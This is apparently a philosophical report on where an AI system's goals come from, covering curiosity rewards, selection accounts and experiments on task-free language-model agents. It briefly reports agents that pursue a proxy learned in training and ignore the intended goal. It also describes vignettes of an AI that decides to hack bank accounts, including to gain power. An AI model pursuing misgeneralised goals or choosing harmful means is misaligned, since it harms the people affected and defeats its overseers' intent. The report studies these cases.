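Self-maintenance explains Ted's thirst quite well, but it explains little about why someone collects stamps or goes on a hunger strike that may kill her. Cuciniello argues that the simplest version of the closure theory makes goals part of ordinary nature, but only by narrowing them to physiological self-maintenance. A more ambitious version includes how organisms regulate and change their own organisation, for example as they develop. It covers more, but Cuciniello thinks it is hard to keep naturalistic.

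Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran suggest in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017) that habits can sustain themselves much as cells do. Practising makes a violinist better and more attached to playing, so she practises again. Her habits support one another and form a way of life that she can maintain or lose, which gives her something at stake besides her body. This is a promising way to extend the theory to human goals. But a drug craving also sustains itself, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict does not regard his craving as his own.

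### What a system was selected for

Ruth Millikan argues in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a part's purpose depends on its history. The purpose is, roughly, whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped, so a heart's purpose is to pump. This also explains how a part can fail, since a heart too damaged to pump still has that purpose.

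*E. coli* gives some support to the historical approach. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that it also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. These chemicals don't help it survive, but they fit receptors that evolved because they usually led the cell to food. Its evolutionary history therefore explains the purpose of the swimming better than its present needs do.

Human goals are often too new for evolution to have selected them. Millikan argues that a mechanism can have a general purpose that gives its products more specific ones. A chameleon's skin has the purpose of matching the background. If the chameleon sits on a tablecloth unlike anything its ancestors saw, the resulting pattern has the purpose of matching that tablecloth. Similarly, the mechanisms that produce desires evolved because desires tended to bring about their own satisfaction, so a desire for a rare stamp has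 the purpose of getting the stamp.

Training could probably play the role of selection. Farnsworth describes a standard model of learning from rewards, in which a learner can make several responses. The probability *r*ᵢ of response *i* changes by

Δ*r*ᵢ = *a* *r*ᵢ(*ρ*ᵢ − *ρ̄*)

where *ρ*ᵢ is the reward for that response, *ρ̄* is the average reward and *a* is the speed of learning. Suppose a program presses a left or right button with equal probability, only the left one earns a reward of 1, and *a* is 0.2. The average reward is 0.5, so the probability of pressing left rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05, to 0.55. After another step it is about 0.60. Biologists use an equation of the same form for the spread of a successful gene. In both cases something becomes more common because of its past effects, and this is what Millikan's account requires. Most neural networks learn by small adjustments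 to their weights, not by competition between complete responses, but patterns in the weights can also persist because they improved earlier results.

It may still be unclear which purpose training has given a system. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The designers wanted them to get the coin, but running right had earned the same rewards during training. Philosophers have a similar dispute about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. Evolution may have selected them for catching flies or for catching small dark things, and in the frogs' usual surroundings, doing one means doing the other.

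History also seems too remote from what a system is doing now. Suppose a random process produced the same weights as a trained network. The two programs would behave identically, but on Millikan's account only the trained one would have purposes. She accepts this kind of result for a creature that comes to exist by accident. Mossio and Bich object that accounts based on selection cannot capture an organism's present capacity to maintain itself, even though selection depends on organisms that have this capacity. Selection may explain what a part is for without explaining what the whole system stands to gain or lose. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests the same, since it often classifies the training process, but not the finished program, as an agent.

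### A reward for learning

An engineer can also give a machine a drive that does not specify a particular task. Psychologists call a drive intrinsic if it does not depend on a task or reward supplied from outside at the time, and curiosity is the usual example. In early attempts to build curious machines, engineers rewarded them for surprise, measured as prediction error. But such a machine can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it will never learn to predict the next pattern of dots.

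In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead. In its simplest form, the reward is

reward = error before learning − error after learning

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed a version for robots. It compares a robot's average prediction error over recent attempts at an activity with its average over slightly earlier attempts. The invented figures below show how such a reward could guide a robot with four activities to choose from. An error of 0 means perfect prediction.

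| Activity | Error on five successive attempts | Reward after each new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a bare wall | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Watching static | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rolling a ball | 0.80, 0.50, 0.32, 0.21, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.18, 0.11, 0.06 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.85, 0.77, 0.69, 0.61, 0.53 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error would settle on the static, which earns it 0.90 every time. If it is rewarded for progress in reducing that error, it tries everything briefly and then concentrates on the ball. By the fifth attempt, the ball earns it only 0.06, so it turns to the blocks. Nobody programmed that order. In an experiment by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007), a robot dog on a play mat at first moved more or less at random, and later concentrated on biting and hitting the toys that responded.

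Cédric Colas and colleagues go further with "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals. Such an agent represents a possible outcome, tries to bring it about, checks whether it has succeeded and rewards itself if it has. It can choose the goals on which it is making the most progress. In 2020 the group described an agent that learned from a partner's descriptions of what the agent had done, then made up new goals by recombining the phrases. For instance, if it had heard about growing a plant and grasping a red cat, it might try to grow a red cat. Some of the goals it invented were impossible.

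### Who wrote the drive?

The obvious objection is that an engineer wrote the reward formula, so the robot's interest in the ball is indirectly the engineer's goal. The usual reply is that people don't choose their drives either, since curiosity and the enjoyment of sugar came from evolution.

Farnsworth turns this reply into a general argument much like Strawson's. An agent may use higher goals to choose lower ones, but the highest must come from chance, selection or design, in people as much as in robots. Unlike Strawson, Farnsworth concludes that free will comes in degrees, which we could measure by counting the levels of goals within an agent. *E. coli* has one level, because it seeks sugar but cannot change the settings that control its swimming. If it could adjust them according to its own plan, it would have two. Farnsworth thinks most or all vertebrates have at least two.

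The reply succeeds against the view that a goal with an outside origin must be someone else's. Engineers, unlike evolution, have intentions, but so did Diana when she made Ernie, and Ernie can think about what to do as well as Bernie can. However, engineers can usually keep changing a robot's drives after building it, which is more like the neuroscientists' continuing control of Plum.

People also seem able to revise more of their goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that users and engineers mostly specify the end goals of AI systems, which then work out sub-goals and plans. A driverless car, for example, chooses the route to a destination set by its passenger. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and found new strategies, but it could not choose to play for a draw instead of a win. Humans and other animals also change their end goals,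 which Chai and Railton attribute to the advantages of flexibility when circumstances change. A robot rewarded for learning is somewhere in between, because it can stop seeking out balls but cannot give up the goal of learning.

### Sampling is not curiosity

A system can also produce many different ideas without any drive to find things out. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) makes this criticism of agents built on language models. Engineers can make a model's outputs more varied by choosing more randomly among likely next words, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Neither method changes the model's weights or gives the model a reason to investigate one thing rather than another.

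For example, an agent studying a new material could generate varied hypotheses and test them in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment it should learn the most from, and use the result to choose the next experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues list four requirements for curiosity and suggest a test for each.

| A curious agent must | Test |
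|---|---|
| Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Improve these predictions from what it observes | See whether its errors fall more than those of an agent that did not make the observations |
| Choose actions for what it expects to learn | See whether it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so without the reward for learning |
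| Retain what it has learned | Clear the text it is working from but leave its long-term memory, and see whether its predictions are still accurate |

For open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth requirement, that the agent choose what to investigate. They think a few existing systems meet the first four, but none fully meets the fifth. The one that comes closest chooses its own questions, but only about data people have given it.

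They are right in their main point that varied behaviour is not evidence of curiosity, just as an undetermined twitch is not evidence of free will. But the fourth requirement seems too strict. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about a visitor, ask good questions and follow up the answers, even if she forgets the conversation within an hour. Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that a language model's predictions can improve as it reads new observations, although its weights do not change. Memory may matter less for curiosity than for keeping goals over time.

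### Examining a goal and keeping it

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that human beings can examine their own desires and ask whether to act on them, while other animals' desires simply move them. A person who steps back from an impulse needs a reason to act on it. She finds one by asking whether the action fits what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a doctor or someone's friend. On this view, if a doctor wants to go home but stays with a patient because of the kind of doctor she is, she has made staying her own goal, whatever first gave her the idea.

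This account fits the hunger striker much better than self-maintenance does. It also gives a different answer to the objection about who wrote the drive, because what matters is what the agent does with a goal after receiving it. But a practical identity also comes from somewhere. The doctor may have taken hers from her parents, and if she must examine it by some further standard, Strawson's regress begins again. Korsgaard thinks the regress ends in our identity as human beings who need reasons to act. She thinks we must value this identity if we value anything, but many philosophers doubt that this follows. A more modest answer is that people examine their values a few at a time while relying on the others. No value then has to be the highest, contrary to what Farnsworth assumes, but the process still starts from values that nobody chose.

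G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might reflect on his life and wholeheartedly endorse a code of strength and honour that requires him to kill. This is a problem for Korsgaard's attempt to derive moral obligations from reflection. It matters less for the claim that reflection makes a goal one's own, since people can have terrible goals of their own. A better objection to that claim is that small children and dogs plainly want things for themselves without examining their desires. Reflection is therefore better understood as a way of taking charge of one's goals than as a requirement for having them.

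None of this obviously requires a living body. A system that could do it would need at least the following:

- **An accurate view of its goals.** It must represent the goals that actually guide its behaviour, and not only produce plausible descriptions of them.
- **The ability to hold back.** It must be able to consider a goal without immediately acting on it.
- **Something to judge by.** It needs other values, and enough memory to apply them consistently.
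- **Control over the result.** If it rejects a goal, the goal must lose its influence on what the system does.

An experimenter could test the last of these by altering the system's verdict and seeing whether its later behaviour changes. If it behaves the same way whatever it concludes, the examination plays no part in shaping its goals. The experimenter could also insert a new goal that conflicts with the system's other values and see whether the system notices the conflict and drops the goal.

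A system could meet all four conditions and still accept a goal that someone had forced on it. When Sally examined her desire to kill George, she accepted it only because the psychologists had also replaced her other values. Reflection can protect an agent from outside influence only if some of the values the agent judges by are free of that influence.

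## Whether a language model's goals come from its prompt

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It does nothing until it has a prompt, so any goal it pursues seems to come from whoever wrote the prompt. This makes the source of its goals look easier to identify than in most systems. Engineers build agents from language models by letting the model's output operate tools, such as a file editor, and adding the results to the text. Researchers have run some of these agents without a task to see what they do.

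### Three places a goal can come from

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the usual kind of agent with a formula:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ, *g*)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t*, which the agent chooses at random from a range of possible actions, some more probable than others. The policy π is the rule that sets these probabilities, based on the goal *g*, which someone has stated in words, and the history *H*ₜ of what the agent has observed and done. In a language model, the weights determine this rule.

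Suppose a town council uses an agent to help with residents' budget proposals. If an official asks for a summary and the agent writes one, the goal comes from the prompt. If the agent also checks every sum without being asked, that habit probably comes from its weights. And if it saved a note yesterday to check the flood-defence figures and checks them today, that goal comes from its stored record.

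These sources are not fully separate. The note affects the model only when software puts it back into the text that the model continues, so it works much like a prompt, except that the model wrote it, in response to an earlier prompt and using weights that training had set. A prompt also has no effect without weights that respond to it. As in the exclusive-or example, we usually cannot say what percentage of an action each source contributed, but we can change one source, keep the others the same, and see whether the action changes.

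### Does a machine act on its own if someone else starts it?

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that self-driving cars and military robots are agents but do not act independently. He compares two children. One plays with her toys while a parent watches, and she acts on her own because the game was her idea. The other rakes leaves because a parent told him to, and the parent makes sure he does it properly. In Nyholm's view, this parent and child are acting together, even if the child does most of the raking. A self-driving car is like the second child, because a passenger chooses the destination and designers and lawmakers set the rules for getting there.

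Nyholm mainly wants to show that people remain responsible for what such machines do, but he allows that a robot might be acting independently if humans had lost control of it. He was not writing about language models, but his comparison fits them quite well. Summarising proposals on request is like raking leaves. An agent whose prompt tells it to do what it wants is harder to classify. It resembles a child sent outside to play, because her parent decided that she would play but left the choice of game to her.

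List answers the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. While the system is active, it can still meet his three conditions for free will. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. He thinks the drone would take initiative even though someone had assigned it the task.

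Nyholm and List can both be right. In List's example, taxi drivers go where their passengers ask, but they still choose to comply and pick the route. List requires an agent to have goals, but he does not require the goals to come from a particular source. He also requires states stable enough to explain what the system does, and he acknowledges that a language model may respond inconsistently to different prompts. He regards it as largely an empirical question whether these models have stable beliefs and goals. If a supposed goal vanished whenever the wording of the prompt changed, it would be hard to call it a state of the system.

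When people judge who caused a harm, they seem to give more weight to who chose the means than to who set the goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and rate, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its user each caused the losses.

| Version of the story | AI | User |
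|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62 | 82 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 80 | 51 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks accounts to get money for it | 78 | 48 |

The AI's rating rose when it chose the means, with no significant further change when it also set the goal. This suggests that many people would consider an AI system a major cause of harm even if its goal came from a prompt. It does not refute Nyholm, because the user's request in the second version was harmless and the crime was the AI's idea.

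### Does the system have to be the source of the goal?

Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some existing agents have "functional" free will, meaning that we need to explain their behaviour in terms of goals, choices and control. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he discusses fictional killer drones and Voyager, a real agent that plays Minecraft. List does not claim that current systems have free will, and he dislikes the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser kind.

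Voyager chose its own tasks, but its overall goal of exploring came from its prompt. It used a language model to propose one task after another, such as making a pickaxe, and stored the programs that worked for later use. Its designers had written a prompt telling the model to discover as many different things as possible. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar agent that reads users' prompts and feedback but sets its next task itself. The paper describes such agents only as appearing to choose their own goals.

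For *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two philosophers in Tehran, this gap is decisive. They distinguish three levels:

- **Functional autonomy:** a system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without human help at the time.
- **Strong free will:** it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
- **Moral responsibility:** it can also respond to norms and give an account of its reasons.

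They place all current AI systems at the first level and think List mistakes this level for free will. Like Kane, they require an agent to be the ultimate source of its own ends, and a system that gets its goal from its developer doesn't meet this requirement. They also worry that companies will escape blame by saying the system made the decision.

List can answer this last worry because he thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. And even if a system were responsible, its developers could be fully responsible too. It is also hard to demand an ultimate source only of machines, because Strawson's Basic Argument suggests that no human meets that demand. The ability to revise one's goals is a more useful test, and it fits the earlier conclusion that reflection lets an agent take charge of its goals. But the two philosophers add that revising goals requires conscious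 feelings such as guilt and pride, because without them nothing would matter to a system. Their evidence is that people ascribe free will to robots mainly when they think the robots have such feelings. This is evidence about people's concept of free will, and it doesn't show that a system needs such feelings to change its goals.

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, bases autonomy on authority rather than on where an agent's goals come from. On this theory, an agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act on their behalf within set limits, which they can revoke. If nobody holds one, the agent is autonomous, even if its goals came from outside. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is therefore autonomous, while an agent that writes code for a developer is not. Holding a mandate is different from owning the agent.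 For example, a company might run an agent and be able to shut it down while one of its customers holds the mandate.

This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for what an agent does, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a goal is the agent's own. If the council revoked its agent's mandate but left it running, the agent would then count as autonomous, even though its weights, notes and interest in flood defences had not changed. Sally, whose values the psychologists replaced, would also count as autonomous once they had left, although the desire to kill George hardly seems her own.

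### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents built on six leading models of the time, with three runs of ten cycles for each model. Between cycles, software restarted the model with the full history, including a private note the model had just written to itself. The agents could save and search memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but they could not run programs.

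Szeider found three patterns. Some agents set themselves a project and worked through it. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, devised an algorithm in which ants leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. Other agents experimented on themselves. In one run, Google's Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but began by reading its notes. The remaining agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. One run of Anthropic's Claude Opus compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

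| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **7** | |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus each kept to one pattern, and Grok showed all three. If the pattern didn't depend on the model, the chance of three or more models being this consistent would be only about 1%.

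These agents had no task, but their prompt described each of them as an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration". It allowed each agent to do what it wanted, but also required it to "proactively choose what to explore". It also explained the cycles, the memory and the operator. So the experiment does not show that the agents would have explored anything without this encouragement, and a prompt about existing in cycles may well lead an agent to philosophize about identity.

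The prompt cannot explain why Opus wrote philosophy and o3 designed algorithms, however, because both had the same one. The weights are the most likely source of the difference, but there are other possible sources. The operator's replies affected some runs, as when Opus changed direction after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn with Gödel's theorems. The philosophical agents also tended to send more messages, so they received more human text. Szeider also used different settings for different models, including maximum response length and randomness. Grok had the lowest randomness setting but varied most, so low randomness alone is unlikely to explain why some models never varied.

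Even if the difference lies in the weights, it may have begun in training, since OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on different data and rewarded different behaviour. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training, and suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a trained bias towards finishing tasks. If so, o3's habit of setting itself projects comes immediately from the model and originally from OpenAI's training. Human habits can have the same two origins, as when a man likes to keep busy because his parents praised him for it.

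In a further experiment, Szeider gave each model the histories of all the others and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). This separates the effect of the weights from that of the stored record more cleanly. Given GPT-5's histories, GPT-5 rated itself 1.0 on average and Sonnet rated itself 7.3. But Grok rated itself 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. The weights and the record both strongly affected what these models wrote about themselves, so a model's statement that a goal is its own is weak evidence that it is.

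### Other agents with nothing to do

Later agents were much less active. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models in charge of simulated public-service files, such as budget proposals or hospital staffing tables. The files contained problems to find, including missing data and overdue reviews, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. Three prompts were open-ended, including "Do what you want", and a fourth asked for a summary. There were 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

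| | Open-ended prompts | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it wrote something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

Under the open-ended prompts, about 80% of runs reached the turn or time limit without producing a file. In 32.4% of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the experiment's design caused some of this inactivity. Prompting agents to look at the files and see what needed doing hardly changed the results.

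The models again differed greatly. Google's Gemma produced nothing in the open-ended runs, while a Swiss model called Apertus produced something in 90% of them. But just over half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate, so a high score doesn't show that a model has rich goals. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these runs with earlier ones in a nearly empty set of folders. The models ranked similarly in both (a rank correlation of 0.79), which suggests that how readily a model starts something is a fairly stable property. Most of the ten models were small or dated, and stronger ones might do more.

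Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. Szeider prompted it to choose what to explore, and it spent ten cycles examining itself. Given the public-service files in this study, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped, and it produced something in only 32% of open-ended runs. The weights were presumably the same, so the prompt and surroundings have a large effect on what an agent does, even when the prompt contains no task.

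In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) proposes removing the task and every trigger, including timers and incoming messages, to see whether any activity continues. A timer does not count as a trigger if it only gives the system time to run and the system's internal state determines what it does. Of the six systems Presgraves rated, the three built to carry out tasks did nothing between tasks except what a schedule called for. The only system to pass was Airi, a companion that Presgraves developed. It is useful to distinguish a timer that only gives a system time to run from one that determines what it does. But a system could pass because its engineers wrote a prompt about being spontaneous and ran it in a loop, so passing would not show where its goals came from.

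### Choosing potions and chasing useless keys

In the experiments above, it is hard to say what counts as choosing a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five models in a game that has exactly six goals. In each of 144 rounds, the player chooses one of six potions and guesses which ingredients to combine, and in which order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four. A surprise test on all six potions follows. Each model played the game 50 times.

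In 40% of rounds, people brewed the potion they had chosen, and they got 64% right in the test. They spread their choices widely and often practised the potions in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply in the test because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices closest to people's and did almost perfectly in the test. But no model reproduced the variety among people, and different runs of the same model were very similar.

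Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the students in the original study had little effect, as did replacing the potions with acrobatic moves. This suggests that the tendency to repeat an easy success comes from the weights. But some choices depended on trivial features of the prompt, such as the order of the potions. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, chose the first potion listed more often than people did. If reordering a list changes which goal a model pursues, the model had no strong preference of its own between the goals. The comparison with people doesn't show whether the goals are the model's own, since a system can have its own goals that are unlike any human's.

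In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B while it pursued a goal from its prompt, which was to move through a grid to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time.

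The researchers suggest that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. This would be a good example of a conflict between the prompt and the weights. But the prompt also explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, which may have drawn the model's attention to keys, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the prompt from those of training.

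Arghal and colleagues also trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. More than half of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's errors seem to come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than from lack of a goal.

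A representation can be readable from a model's activity without affecting its behaviour. To test for an effect, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing every layer's activity at the words that describe the grid is similar to giving the model a new description, so this is weak evidence for a separate inner goal that could be changed by itself.

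### A test in five steps

Each of these studies varies one or two things. This report proposes the following test to combine them. Suppose an agent without a task keeps returning to ant colonies, run after run.

1. **Change the prompt but not the weights.** Researchers would use many wordings, some with no mention of exploring, and start each run with an empty memory. If the agent studies ants only under certain wordings, they supply the goal or at least trigger it. If it studies ants under nearly all of them, the weights carry a lasting tendency. If it returns to ants only after the researchers restore its old notes, the stored record carries the goal.
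2. **Change the training but not the prompt.** Comparing o3 with Opus changes thousands of things at once. It would be better to train copies of one model that differ in a single respect, such as one set of documents or one kind of reward. If the interest in ants disappears, that part of training helped to produce it. If copies with the same training but different random starting weights take up different subjects, chance played a part.
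3. **Change the goal inside the model.** Researchers would look for activity that represents ants as something to pursue, and replace it with activity for bees without changing the text. If the agent then plans, gathers information and corrects mistakes in ways that suit a study of bees, they have found a proximate cause of its behaviour. If it merely mentions bees more often, they have probably found a topic and not a goal. If nothing changes, the activity may be a by-product, or the method may be too crude.
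4. **Give contrary instructions.** Researchers would ask the agent to study rivers, then withdraw the request and delete any notes about ants. If it goes back to ants, the goal does not need support from the current prompt. If it never does, the earlier interest was probably weak.
5. **Trace the goal to the training data.** Researchers would estimate which documents contributed most to the interest in ants, then retrain the model without them to check. If a few documents that someone wrote for this purpose account for it, the goal resembles one that a manipulator implanted. If many unrelated texts each contributed a little, it resembles an interest that a child picks up while growing up.

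The fourth step is the easiest to misread. An unwilling addict's craving persists whatever anyone tells him, but that does not make it more his own. An agent that drops the topic of ants when asked may be acting on another trained goal, such as being helpful. A more informative test would compare how the agent responds to a bare order and to a good reason, such as that other researchers have already answered its question about ants. If it responds more to the reason than to the order, it has at least some ability to examine its goals.

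The second and fifth steps lead to an awkward result if we use Deery and Nahmias's account of causal sources. Suppose a company wanted its model to love ants and would have kept retraining it until it did. The company's decision would then have a more stable relation to the model's behaviour than anything in the model, as Diana's decision does to Ernie's theft. If the interest in ants was instead an accident of training, the model could be the source of its own behaviour. So a model's unintended quirks would be more its own than the values its developers meant to give it. Someone can avoid this conclusion by judging whether an influence overrode existing values. Initial training overrides none, because a network with random weights has no values, but later retraining might override those of a finished model.

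The test could refute the claim that a particular goal comes only from the current prompt. But it could not show that the goal has no source outside the system, because every weight in a trained network comes from its random starting value and the changes made in training. It also would not show whether studying ants feels like anything to the agent, or who should be held responsible for the results.
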